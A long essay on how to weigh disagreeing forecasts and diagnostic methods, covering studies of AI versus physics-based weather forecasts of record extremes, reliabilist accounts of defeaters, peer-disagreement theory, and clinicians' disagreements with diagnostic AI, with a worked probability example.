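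The AI models do very well on ordinary benchmarks. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared forecasts over land for 2020. GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three AI models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times.

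Zhang and colleagues then counted a heat record whenever the temperature in a grid square exceeded the highest value in ERA5 for that square and calendar month between 1979 and 2017, and they defined cold and wind records in the same way. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave could produce many heat records by covering neighbouring squares.

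On these cases the ranking reversed, and HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage at short ones. The AI models forecast too few records, and were too cool on record hot days and too warm on record cold days. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather passed the old record. The same pattern appeared in 2018. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models behave as if they had a soft limit near the most extreme weather in their training data, while physical equations have no such limit.

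They recommended running both kinds of model in parallel. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events. The study tested only deterministic AI models, which give one number for each place and time. But Dumé (2026) reported in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that Zhang and Engelke suspected newer AI models that forecast probabilities would have similar trouble.

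### The forecaster's dilemma

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored forecasts only where a record had occurred. This can favour a bad forecaster. Suppose 5 days out of 100 set a heat record. A careful forecaster predicts a record on 6 days and is right on 4 of them. An alarmist predicts a record every day. On the 5 record days, the careful forecaster makes one error and the alarmist makes none. Over all 100 days, the careful forecaster makes 3 errors and the alarmist makes 95.

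Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, named the problem and showed that it also affects forecasts of amounts. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and several forecasters. One made the best possible use of the available information, and another had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all outcomes, the first forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the second had 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the second forecaster had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

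HRES doesn't add anything on purpose, but deterministic AI models tend to err in the opposite direction because engineers usually train them to minimize squared error, and the single number with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. HRES instead calculates one possible future in full. Suppose the local record is 41 °C, and on ten summer days HRES forecasts 42. Five of those days reach 42 and the other five reach only 38. An AI model that has learned from similar days forecasts the average, 40, each time. On the five record days, HRES is right and the AI model is 2 degrees too low. On the other five, HRES is 4 degrees too high and the AI model is 2 degrees too high. Someone who scores only the record days will prefer HRES, but over all ten days its mean squared error is 8 and the AI model's is 4.

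The example also casts doubt on the ceiling. The AI model's forecasts are right on average, and they look too low on the record days only because someone picked those days for being hot. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds for any perfect forecast of the average. In a given forecast situation, raising the temperature threshold for including a day either widens the average gap between forecast and outcome or leaves it the same. Errors that grow with the margin of the record are therefore expected from a deterministic AI model whether or not it has a ceiling, so they can't show whether it has one.

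Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran other checks. HRES also did better on curves that account for false alarms, and on cases where both it and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record. Their finding therefore doesn't depend entirely on scoring only observed records.

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then studied how much the scoring matters. They compared how well HRES, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a newer AI model, Aurora, forecast records over land in 2022, one to ten days ahead. All four models started from the same ECMWF estimate of the current weather, and the researchers scored them against that same series of estimates.

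When they scored only the observed records, HRES generally came first, as before. They then used a weighted squared error, which Robert Taggart had proposed in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) as a way round the dilemma. It covers every case but ignores differences below the record, so false alarms count. On this score HRES was considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best. Counts of hits and errors, pooled over all lead times, show why:

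| Record | Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 0.95 |
| Cold | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 0.45 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

HRES catches more records, and Aurora's record forecasts are more often right. Which model is better depends on how much a miss matters compared with a false alarm, and the scores weight these differently. Scoring only observed records gives false alarms no weight, while Taggart's score gives them three times the weight of a miss of the same size. If the record is 41 °C, the penalty is 1 point for forecasting 40 °C on a day that reaches 42 °C, and 3 points for forecasting 42 °C on a day that reaches 40 °C. Biegert and colleagues point out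 that this weighting may be wrong for users who fear a missed disaster more than a needless warning, and that any score based on squared error favours models trained to minimise it.

They also tried a score that first turns each model's forecasts into probabilities, using what happened after similar forecasts from that model. In the ten-day example, HRES's 42 and the AI model's 40 would both become a 50% chance of a record. With this correction, neither kind of model consistently scored better. In a further analysis, they found that all four models' forecasts were roughly equally informative about coming records, though Pangu-Weather's were the least informative. The rankings had differed mostly because the models were miscalibrated in different ways.

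An earlier comparison on 2020 data was more favourable to AI. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) applied the same correction and found that GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds. In both studies the researchers fitted the correction to the same data they tested it on, so the scores show what the forecasts could achieve with ideal correction. A weather service that had to fit its correction to data from earlier years would probably do somewhat worse.

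### Which data count as the weather

Nobody measures the temperature in every grid square of the world, so researchers score forecasts against an estimate. Two candidates are ERA5 and the HRES analysis, which is the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts each forecast. They differ, partly because the HRES analysis has a finer grid and comes from a newer version of ECMWF's model. An AI model trained on ERA5 also learns ERA5's peculiarities, so it has an advantage when researchers score it against ERA5. HRES has a similar advantage when they score it against its own analysis.

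The usual practice is to score each kind of model against the data closest to it, and Zhang and colleagues followed this in their main comparison. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested what difference it makes. They took two-day forecasts for 2020, used ERA5 to identify the records, and measured the errors against each set of data in turn:

| Record | Model | Typical error against ERA5 | Typical error against the HRES analysis |
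|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| Heat (°C) | GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Wind (m/s) | HRES | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| Wind (m/s) | GraphCast | 1.59 | 1.51 |

The forecasts and the record events are the same in both columns. For heat, GraphCast is better against ERA5 and HRES is better against its own analysis. Scoring each model against the data closest to it means comparing 0.87 with 1.42, which makes HRES look far better. Cold records and temperature errors over all days showed the same reversal, so it isn't limited to extremes. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records against either dataset. That part of the original finding looks sturdier, although the AI models did better against ERA5 when both they and HRES had forecast a wind record.

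Zhang and colleagues also ran a test with a single standard, the HRES analysis, and HRES won that too. But the test can't show that HRES would have won if the standard had been ERA5.

The two datasets disagree about which records occurred. In the 2020 sample, ERA5 contained 7,754 heat records and the HRES analysis contained 4,102, but only 2,548 were in both. A forecast of a record can therefore count as a hit against one dataset and a false alarm against the other.

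### AI models that forecast probabilities

Many of these difficulties come from asking for a single number. Weather services also run ensembles, which are sets of slightly different forecasts for the same day. The share of forecasts that exceed the record gives the probability of breaking it. If the record is 41 °C, an ensemble that averages 40 °C can still give a 30% chance of a new record. ECMWF has long run a physics-based ensemble, and engineers have recently built AI ensembles.

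Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's over land in 2022. Their main score is a penalty that reflects both the chance of a record and its size, and it includes days without one. Measured against ERA5, all four AI ensembles did better than ECMWF's on heat and cold at every lead time. Two days ahead, their penalties were 18% to 34% lower for heat and 34% to 41% lower for cold. Ten days ahead, the advantage for heat was 2% to 10%. For wind, three of the four did better at the record threshold. The fourth, GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, had a penalty 29% higher than ECMWF's at two days.

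The researchers then moved the threshold further beyond the old record, where a ceiling in the AI models should have reduced their accuracy most. The AI models' advantage grew for heat and mostly held for cold. For wind, it shrank at longer lead times, and two of the three leading models fell slightly behind ECMWF's ensemble at ten days. However, the heat result at the most distant threshold in the main comparison rests on only 28 observed cases, some of which may belong to the same heatwave.

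A better score also doesn't necessarily mean better forecasts of the records that occur. For WeatherNext 2, one of the AI ensembles, about 99% of the advantage on two-day heat records came from days without a record, because it gave less probability to records that never happened. On days that did set a heat record, its forecasts were about 3% worse than ECMWF's. The other three AI ensembles did better than ECMWF's on both kinds of day at the record threshold. When the researchers used the HRES analysis as the standard, three of the four AI ensembles generally lost their lead on heat at the record threshold, though most regained it further out.

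Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, studied heat alone, on a finer grid and up to five days ahead. They compared WeatherNext 2 and another AI ensemble, WeatherGen, with ECMWF's ensemble in 2022, using the HRES analysis as the standard. Three days ahead, the two AI ensembles' probabilities of a record scored 24% and 21% better than ECMWF's. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction reduced ECMWF's share to 9% to 16%, so physics-based forecasts don't have to miss so many records, but the corrected ensemble still scored worse overall.

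With ERA5 as the standard, these results became mixed, and ECMWF's ensemble gave better record probabilities at some lead times. Wessel and colleagues therefore turned to readings from 5,778 weather stations. Measured against these, WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than ECMWF's ensemble on heat records three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead. WeatherGen was 7% and 16% better. Station readings are the best standard anyone in this dispute has used, because neither AI model was trained on them directly. They aren't fully independent, since ERA5 and the HRES analysis both use them.

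These results are strong evidence against a general claim that AI models can't forecast weather beyond the historical record. Contrary to suspicion, AI ensembles have so far done no worse than physics-based ones on heat. The results are weaker for wind, and both studies of ensembles cover a single year. It is also unclear whether the AI models really extrapolated, because they learned from the whole world, and a temperature that is new for one town may be ordinary in a similar place elsewhere. GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented rain of 2024 well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred in other regions. The generality problem arises here too, since whether a case lies outside the training data depends on how one describes it.

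### What a forecaster may conclude

Suppose HRES forecasts a heat record for a city and Aurora doesn't. The forecaster should look for past cases in which HRES forecast a record and Aurora did not. AI models have smaller errors on ordinary days and HRES has smaller errors on days that set records, but the forecaster doesn't yet know which kind of day this will be. Lerch and colleagues show that this dilemma disappears if people group cases by what was forecast instead of by what happened. This is close to Comesaña's advice to use the class that matches the evidence.

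In Biegert and colleagues' October study, for every 1,000 heat records, HRES forecast 531 and raised 990 false alarms, while Aurora forecast 268 and raised 112. At least 263 of HRES's hits must therefore have been records that Aurora missed, and at least 878 of its false alarms must have been ones that Aurora avoided. So when HRES forecast a heat record and Aurora didn't, a record came between 21% and 38% of the time. The same calculation gives 27% to 61% for cold records and 31% to 40% for wind records.

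So the forecaster shouldn't dismiss the prediction of a record, but at least for heat and wind, she shouldn't assume it's right. Heat records made up about one in 600 cases in Van Velthoven and colleagues' 2020 sample, and a 21% chance is more than a hundred times higher. If missing a record would cost the city ten times as much as a needless warning, she should warn whenever the chance is above about 9%, as it clearly is here. The range comes from one year, pools forecasts from one to ten days ahead and treats the HRES analysis as the truth, so she should use counts from her own region and lead time instead if she can get them.

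If Aurora forecasts a heat record and HRES doesn't, these figures don't show how likely Aurora is to be right. Aurora's forecasts of heat records were right 71% of the time, but HRES may have forecast most of the same records, and the published counts are compatible with any success rate for those that only Aurora forecast.

An AI ensemble would give her better evidence than a single AI forecast, if she checks what share of its forecasts exceed the record and not only their average. She has more reason to give weight to the physics-based model for wind, since Aurora missed 90% of wind records and the AI ensembles' advantage was least consistent there. If several AI models all forecast an ordinary day, she shouldn't treat each forecast as independent evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models they tested tended to be wrong about the same records, possibly because they were all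 trained on ERA5.

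## When a dissenting method defeats the justification

The doctor has believed since nine o'clock that her patient is ill. At ten the laboratory reports that B is negative, and she must decide whether she is still justified in believing it. Philosophers call anything that removes a belief's justification a defeater. John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the belief is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the believer's grounds don't indicate the truth in this case.

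The same testimony can both rebut and undercut a belief. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, describes a museum visitor, Dina, who sees a red-looking sculpture and believes that it is red. A staff member then tells her that the sculpture is white and that hidden red lamps are shining on it. The first claim rebuts her belief. The second undercuts it, because a red sculpture and a white one would both look red in that light. If Dina had heard only about the lamps, she would have lost her reason to think the sculpture was red without gaining any reason to think it was white.

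B's negative result can rebut A's diagnosis or undercut it. On its own, it is a rebutting defeater, because it is some evidence that this patient is healthy and doesn't indicate why A might be wrong. But suppose the laboratory reviews the past month and finds that B was negative for 14 of the last 16 patients whom A had called ill from a portable scan. A may be unreliable on portable scans. If so, the doctor has a reason to discount A's next positive from the portable machine even before anyone runs B on that patient, although she has no particular reason to think the patient is healthy. The pattern undercuts A only if B works properly on these patients. A faulty scanner can't affect B, but if B needs sputum, bedridden patients who get portable scans may be too weak to cough up a good sample, and then the same 14 disagreements would count against B.

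### Goldman's clause about unused processes

The simplest form of reliabilism can't explain either kind of defeat. If A is reliable, the doctor's belief still comes from a reliable process after B's result arrives, so it should be as justified as before. Goldman noticed the problem in 1979 and illustrated it with a man called Jones, whose parents tell him that he had amnesia when he was seven and later developed false memories of that year. They made the story up, and his memories are accurate. Jones has excellent reason to trust his parents but goes on believing his memories anyway. His beliefs seem unjustified even though memory is reliable.

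Goldman first considered requiring Jones to believe that his memory is reliable, but Jones stubbornly does believe this. Requiring a reliable process to have produced that further belief would deny justified beliefs to animals and young children, who have no beliefs about where their beliefs come from. Goldman therefore looked at what Jones failed to do, which was to think through the evidence his parents had given him. The resulting clause makes a belief justified if it meets two conditions:

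- A reliable process produced it.
- No other reliable or conditionally reliable process was available to the believer that would have led him to drop the belief if he had used it as well.

This is only a sufficient condition for justification, but later reliabilists usually also take a belief to be unjustified if such a process was available. Goldman accepts that Jones would have lost some true beliefs by heeding his parents, but Jones couldn't have known that. Similarly, a doctor may be right to give weight to B's negative answer, even though doing so will sometimes move her away from the truth.

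How Goldman's clause applies to her depends on whether the laboratory has run B. Suppose it has, and she ignores the result. Believing B is a process that is right nine times in ten, and it would have led her to drop her belief, so she is unjustified under the clause. But a colleague who believed B's negative result and ignored A's positive one would be unjustified for the same reason. A's better record makes no difference, because a single reliable process that would have led someone to drop a belief is enough to defeat its justification. If the relevant process is instead weighing both results by their records, she might do this and still think that the patient is probably ill. Her justification would then be left intact, although she ought to be less sure of her belief than she was at nine o'clock, because the clause can remove a justification but can't reduce one.

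Next, suppose that nobody has run B, and the sample is still in the refrigerator. Goldman doesn't count gathering new evidence as an available process. He had in mind processes like recalling evidence and working out what it implies. This restriction also answers an objection from Jonathan Kvanvig, who pointed out that a believer could always go and ask some competent person who disagrees. Without it, a test that nobody had thought of running could make a belief unjustified.

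However, the restriction may excuse too much. Lyons, in *Goldman on Evidence and Reliability*, defends Goldman's approach but gives two examples that are hard to reconcile. A doctor has had plenty of time to read a medical journal on her desk, which contains new evidence against something she believes. Her belief seems unjustified. Someone else has excellent reason to think the book on his desk has 256 pages. He would find that it has 249 if he opened it, but his belief seems justified. Lyons calls the first kind of case a normative defeater, meaning that there was something more the believer should have done. An unopened message with B's result is like the journal, while a test that nobody ordered is more like the book, unless the hospital requires B after every positive scan. Justification seems to depend on whether the doctor's job obliged her to look, which reliability alone doesn't determine.

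Philosophers disagree about how far such obligations extend. Hilary Kornblith described a headstrong young physicist who pays so little attention to criticism that he doesn't hear a colleague's devastating objection. Lyons thinks the physicist's belief is unjustified. Beddor (2015), in *Process Reliabilism’s Troubles with Defeat*, agrees that something is wrong with the physicist but doubts that it defeats this particular belief.

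Finally, B may be no better than a coin flip. Believing its results is then not a reliable process, so its disagreement shouldn't defeat the doctor's justification. But suppose she has read a convincing validation study of B and doesn't know that the study is fraudulent. She is then in the same position as Jones, whose parents lied to him. Trusting one's parents is generally reliable, and so is trusting published studies. Either process would have led the believer to give up the belief. A worthless test can therefore defeat the justification for a belief if the believer has good reason to think that the test works.

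### Beddor's counterexamples and the replies

In 2015 Beddor argued that the clause gives neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition for defeat. His case against sufficiency involves the philosopher Peter Unger, who was an extreme sceptic in 1975. Harry sees a tree and believes that it is there. He is very good at predicting what the Unger of 1975 would advise, and he admires Unger so much that he would follow the advice. If he thought about Unger now, he would predict that Unger would tell him to suspend judgement about the tree, and he would do so. A reliable process that would have made him drop the belief is therefore available to him. But Harry isn't thinking about Unger and has no reason to doubt his eyes, so his belief is surely justified.

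One might object that Harry's skill produces beliefs about Unger and affects his belief about the tree only indirectly. Beddor answers by treating predicting the advice and following it as a single process, which ends directly in suspended judgement about the tree. To address the worry that this process may seem too sceptical to be reliable, he replaces Unger with an invented philosopher, Shmunger, who has true beliefs about mathematics, physics and history and is a sceptic only about trees. Copying Shmunger is a reliable process because it produces many true beliefs and no false ones, and it would still make Harry stop believing that there is a tree.

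Beddor's case against necessity is closer to what happens in hospitals. Masha, who is usually reliable, tells Clarence that her department will have a job opening in the autumn. Victor, the department head, later tells him that budget cuts have ended the search. Clarence hates Victor so much that he can't believe anything Victor says, and no amount of reflection would change this. After Victor's report, Clarence's belief that there will be an opening looks unjustified. Yet no process available to him would have led him to drop it, because he can't take Victor at his word. Under the clause, a doctor too prejudiced against the laboratory to take any of its results seriously would likewise be excused, when her prejudice ought to count against her.

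A reliabilist can try to avoid the problem by saying that B's result changes the process. After ten o'clock the doctor is relying on A while ignoring B's contrary result, and this new process may be unreliable. In effect, this judges reliability using only the past cases in which the two methods disagreed. Those cases are sensible ones for the doctor to consult, but Beddor asks why ignoring a defeater should always make a process unreliable. If A has usually been right in such disagreements, ignoring B is still fairly reliable.

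Another repair is to require that the believer could and *should* have used the alternative process. This handles the case of Harry, who had no reason to consult his inner Unger. Goldman used the words "could and should" when discussing Jones, although his clause contains only the "could". But this "should" concerns good believing, and Goldman had promised to explain justification without relying on such notions.

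In his 2026 book, Beddor offers two replacements. One, Reasons Reliabilism, starts from reasons instead of unused processes. A state, such as a visual experience, gives a believer an initial reason for a belief if she has a reliable process available that would take her from that state to the belief. Defeaters are further reasons of the same kind to think either that the belief is false or that the original reason doesn't indicate the truth. On this view, Harry keeps his justification, because his skill would produce neither the belief that there is no tree nor the belief that his eyes are misleading him. Clarence still looks like a difficulty, but Beddor suggests that a process is available only to people who are able to use it, and Clarence can't bring himself to believe Victor.

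Reasons Reliabilism does better than Goldman's clause when something defeats the defeater. Suppose the laboratory tells the doctor that the chemical it used for B was spoiled. B's negative result should no longer trouble her, but believing B is still a generally reliable process, so under Goldman's clause her belief stays defeated. Beddor borrows a procedure from Pollock that works in rounds. Every reason starts "in". In each later round, a reason is in unless one of its defeaters was in during the previous round. A reason survives if it stays in from some round onwards.

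| Reason | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's yes | in | out | in |
| B's no | in | out | out |
| Notice that the chemical was spoiled | in | in | in |

Without the notice, the procedure never settles. A's yes and B's no rebut each other, so both start in, go out, come back in, and so on forever. Neither stays in, so the doctor isn't justified in believing either answer. That would be a good result for two equally reliable methods, but the procedure as Beddor sets it out doesn't account for the strength of a reason, so A's better record makes no difference. Pollock's later work added degrees of justification.

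Beddor's other replacement, Credal Reliabilism, handles strength better because it is about degrees of confidence. It counts a degree of confidence as justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce accurate ones, where 90% confidence in a truth is more accurate than 60%. To conditionalise on new evidence is to adopt the confidence one previously had on the supposition that the evidence would turn up. Beddor uses R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew's proof that for any plan that doesn't conditionalise on the evidence, some plan that does is certain to be more accurate. A doctor who ignores B's no is therefore not conditionalising on everything she knows.

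The theorem depends on adding up accuracy before and after the evidence arrives, and Beddor concedes that the guarantee would be lost if only the final confidence were scored. Since nobody conditionalises perfectly, he suggests that a person might need only to use the most reliable process she is capable of. The doctor can't do the calculation perfectly in her head, but she can become less sure when a fairly good test contradicts her. This is the most useful reliabilist account of her situation because it allows B to weaken her justification without destroying it.

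### Judging a dissenter without begging the question

To decide how much less confident to be, the doctor must judge how likely B is to be right this time. Philosophers disagree about what a person may consider in making this judgment. The Independence principle, as stated in Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, forbids people to rely on the reasoning behind their initial belief when they assess someone who disagrees with it. They may consider the dissenter's intelligence, evidence, sobriety and past success, but they may not argue that the dissenter must be wrong because their own answer is right.

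Christensen's main argument for Independence is that without it anyone could dismiss any disagreement. A person with no training could reason that since his view is true, all the experts who reject it are mistaken, and their opposition is no reason for doubt. Independence also gives a plausible result in ordinary cases. Suppose two friends often work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and when they have disagreed, each has been right as often as the other. This time one gets $43 a share and the other gets $45. Even most opponents of Independence agree that the first friend should now be much less confident of $43, and not much more confident of it than of $45.

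Critics such as Jennifer Lackey and Ernest Sosa respond with cases in which someone starts out nearly certain. Suppose the first friend did the sum on paper, checked it, and repeated it several ways on a good calculator, always getting $43. The other friend, who seems to have been just as careful, announces $45. It seems reasonable for the first friend to stay confident and suspect that something odd has happened to the other. But her only reason for suspecting this appears to be that the answer isn't $45, which is the point in dispute.

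Christensen replies that she has another reason. Two people who use such careful methods will almost never sincerely report different answers, so when they do, something strange has probably happened to one of them. She knows that she isn't joking, that she was paying attention and that she hasn't taken any drugs, but she can't be as sure of these things about her friend. This argument doesn't depend on her answer being $43, and she could have written it down before the bill arrived. It also explains why she can't keep to her answer after quick mental arithmetic, when by far the most likely explanation is an ordinary slip that neither of them would have noticed making.

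Trick questions raise a different problem for Independence. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ruth works out that the ball costs 5 cents, and sees along the way that most people would blurt out 10 cents. Her friend, who is normally as good at sums as she is, says 10 cents. Ruth naturally concludes that her friend made the common mistake. But she knows that 10 cents is a mistake only from her own working, which she must set aside under Independence.

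A defender of Independence can reply that much of what Ruth noticed doesn't depend on her answer. Anyone can see that a quick subtraction gives 10 cents and that puzzle setters favor questions with a tempting wrong answer. Ruth may use these facts as evidence that her friend is more likely than usual to have made a hasty mistake. This reply no longer works if the friend says she also noticed the quick answer, distrusted it, checked it and still got 10 cents. Ruth's remaining reason for confidence is then a short proof that she can see is correct, and it is hard to believe she must ignore it. Christensen's argument about careful checking applies again, since she can check the proof in several ways, but it justifies her confidence only by her having checked, not by the proof itself.

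Healed scars from old tuberculosis can look like active disease. If the hospital's records show that A is often wrong about people who have had tuberculosis before, the doctor may use this patient's medical history to discount A's yes. But if she calls the mark a scar only because she already thinks he is healthy, she is assuming what she needs to show.

### Equal weight and total evidence

Independence specifies what people should leave out when they weigh a disagreement, but not how far they should change their minds. According to the equal weight view, someone who disagrees with a peer should give the peer's opinion as much weight as her own, unless she has independent reason to think the peer less reliable on this question. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), which named the view, states it in terms of what she would have expected beforehand. Her confidence that she is right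 should match how likely she would have thought this, before working on the question, if she had supposed that the two of them would disagree in circumstances like these. If she is more confident than that, she is treating the disagreement as evidence of her own superiority, and Elga argues that she could use a series of such disagreements to build up a worthless record in her own favour.

Christensen shows that equal weight can't always mean splitting the difference, though people often take it that way. Suppose someone is 92% confident of an answer, having allowed for her own mistakes, and then learns that a peer has independently reached 91%. The peer's agreement should make her more confident, but splitting the difference would make her slightly less so.

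Thomas Kelly objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that the equal weight view neglects the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the evidence supports only 20% confidence in a claim, but two peers misjudge it and reach 70% and 90%. On the equal weight view, a compromise at 80% seems reasonable, although neither peer has done anything to justify such high confidence. On Kelly's total evidence view, what they should believe depends on both the original evidence and what each of them concluded from it. If one peer has correctly reached 20% and the other has wrongly reached 80%, the correct one may therefore stay below 50%.

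Kelly's view may correctly describe who is justified, but it doesn't help either person find out which of them that is, because the one who misjudged the evidence feels just as sure of having read it correctly. Christensen adds that a defender of the equal weight view doesn't have to approve of the compromise at 80%. Both peers responded properly to the disagreement, but they are still at fault for misjudging the original evidence. The equal weight view is a rule for responding to one piece of evidence, the disagreement, and can't be expected to correct every earlier mistake.

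Christensen also explains why the correct peer should go all the way to 50%, although an outsider who saw the same evidence and both opinions should stay lower. For the outsider, one opinion supports the correct reading and the other opposes it. The correct peer can't count her own opinion as support, because reaching a conclusion is no check on whether she reached it properly. Similarly, if the doctor believes that the patient is ill only because A's answer was yes, her belief and that answer are one piece of evidence, so she can't count both against B.

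### When the two methods have unequal records

A and B aren't peers, because B is wrong five times as often. Also, unlike the people in these examples, the doctor hasn't worked out an answer herself. She has two reports, and her only reason for her initial belief is that she trusts A.

Under Independence, she therefore can't argue that B must be wrong because A has shown that the patient is ill. She can still prefer A for its better record, because the hospital had that record before this patient arrived. Christensen's remark about the restaurant bill suggests testing any other reason to discount B by whether the hospital could have written it down in advance. A rule to disregard B when the sample is more than two days old passes this test, but a decision to disregard B because its answer today is surprising fails unless surprising answers from B have often been wrong before.

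Elga's version of the equal weight view is useful here because it doesn't require the two methods to be peers, so the doctor needn't treat their results as equally good. Her confidence that A is right should match how often A was right in past cases where its answer was yes and B's was no. She can't work out that figure from the totals of 20 and 100 errors.

On Kelly's total evidence view, she should also take account of what the scan itself supports, but she can do this only if she can read scans. If she can't, her only evidence besides the rest of the patient's file is A's yes and B's no, and she should respond the same way on Kelly's view as on Elga's. Even rejecting Independence would help her little, because it would entitle her to use the reasoning that led to the disputed answer, and A's reasoning is opaque. Unlike Ruth, who can point to her proof, someone who relies on A can point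 only to its record when another method disagrees.

### Disagreements between clinicians and diagnostic AI

A radiologist who has read the scan herself and found it clear is in a position more like Ruth's. When A then outputs yes, the disagreement is between her and A, and she has her own reasoning to defend.

Whether A can be her peer depends on how "peer" is defined. Christensen counts people as peers if they are generally equally reliable on the kind of question at issue, and a program can meet that standard. Many philosophers also require peers to have the same evidence, but the radiologist and the program usually don't. She may know that the patient has lost weight and had a fever, while A has only the image. Two colleagues in this position would tell each other what they had seen. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare* (2020),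 argue that opacity prevents this exchange. The clinician can't ask the program for its reasons and compare them with her own, which makes it hard to tell whether its diagnosis is reliable in this case and weakens her authority as the expert.

The radiologist doesn't need to settle whether A is a peer to decide what to believe, though. A thermometer isn't a peer, but a reading of 40 °C should still worry a doctor who thought her patient had no fever. The radiologist needs to know how often she and A have each been right when they disagreed about scans like this one. Knowing that she is sober and serious helps her less than it helps the careful diner, because a classifier can't be drunk or joking. But A may have received the wrong patient's scan or a badly cropped one, and she can check for both before changing her mind.

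In *Responsibility, Second Opinions and Peer-Disagreement* (2022), Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose letting an AI system give the second opinion that a colleague might otherwise give. If the system agrees with the physician in charge, the diagnosis stands; if it disagrees, the physician must ask another human for an opinion. This "rule of disagreement" saves specialists' time in the many cases where physician and system agree, and it leaves responsibility for the hard cases with people who can explain themselves.

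The rule can miss errors in two ways. If the physician and the program make the same mistake, the case never reaches a third reader. The third reader may also make the same mistakes as the physician. If two radiologists trained in the same way tend to miss the same faint shadows, the second will side with the first in the cases where the program could have helped. A hospital that uses the rule should therefore sometimes settle a disagreement with a different kind of test instead of another reader.

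It also matters whether a radiologist sees A's answer before making her own reading. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that the radiologists thought came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. These readers gave the suggestions far more weight than their own judgment. A radiologist who has seen A's answer may therefore agree with it because of the answer rather than the scan, so she should record her own reading first if it is to count as a second opinion.

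Physicians may also defer for reasons that have nothing to do with evidence. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel warn in *"I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That, Doctor"* (2023) that diagnostic programs can shift the burden of proof, so that a physician has to justify disagreeing with a program but not agreeing with it. If the program has the better record in disagreements of the relevant kind, it is fair to ask her for a reason. But a negative result from a good independent test counts as one, even if she can't explain how the program went wrong.

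Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, and the bioethicist Karin Jongsma separate belief from decision, as Smart and colleagues did. In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), they argue that a physician can be justified in believing a reliable algorithm's result, but must consider what would be good for the patient before acting on it. So she can accept that A is probably right and still order another test before starting a dangerous treatment.

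Giorgia Pozzi's *Testimonial Injustice in Medical Machine Learning* (2023) discusses patients whose accounts conflict with a program's output. One example is a woman with endometriosis who lost access to care after a program called NarxCare gave her a high risk score for opioid misuse. The likely cause was medicine that vets had prescribed for her dogs, which the prescription database listed under her name. Her explanation was a clear undercutting defeater because it gave her doctors a reason to distrust the score without establishing her true risk. They could have checked it by calling the vet.

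## What disagreements show, worked out in numbers

If the hospital had recorded both methods' results for each patient, the doctor could count how often A was right when its answer was yes and B's was no. But she has only the two error totals, 20 and 100, so she has to assume something about how often both methods fail on the same patient.

The simplest assumption is that their errors are independent given the truth. Among patients who really are ill, A then fails equally often whether or not B does, and the same goes for healthy patients. Suppose also that B is wrong about 10% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. B then fails on 10% of the 980 patients A got right, and on 10% of the 20 it got wrong:

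| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 882 | 98 |
| A wrong | 18 | 2 |

On a yes/no question, two methods disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. That happens with 98 + 18 = 116 patients, and A is right about 98 of them. So when all the doctor knows is that the methods disagree, her confidence in A should fall from 98% to 84.5%. If *a* and *b* are the reliabilities of the two methods, the general formula is:

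P(A right, given disagreement) = *a*(1 − *b*) / [*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)]

The numerator is the share of cases where A is right and B is wrong. The denominator is that share plus the share of cases where B is right and A is wrong.

When the methods agree, A is right about 882 of 884 patients, or 99.8%. The table also shows why B is worth running even though it is the worse method. Of A's 20 errors, 18 are among the 116 disagreements, so a hospital that gave those patients a perfect third test would find 90% of A's errors by retesting fewer than 12% of its patients. (If A and B failed together on more than two patients, B would catch fewer of A's errors, and A would be right in a larger share of the disagreements.)

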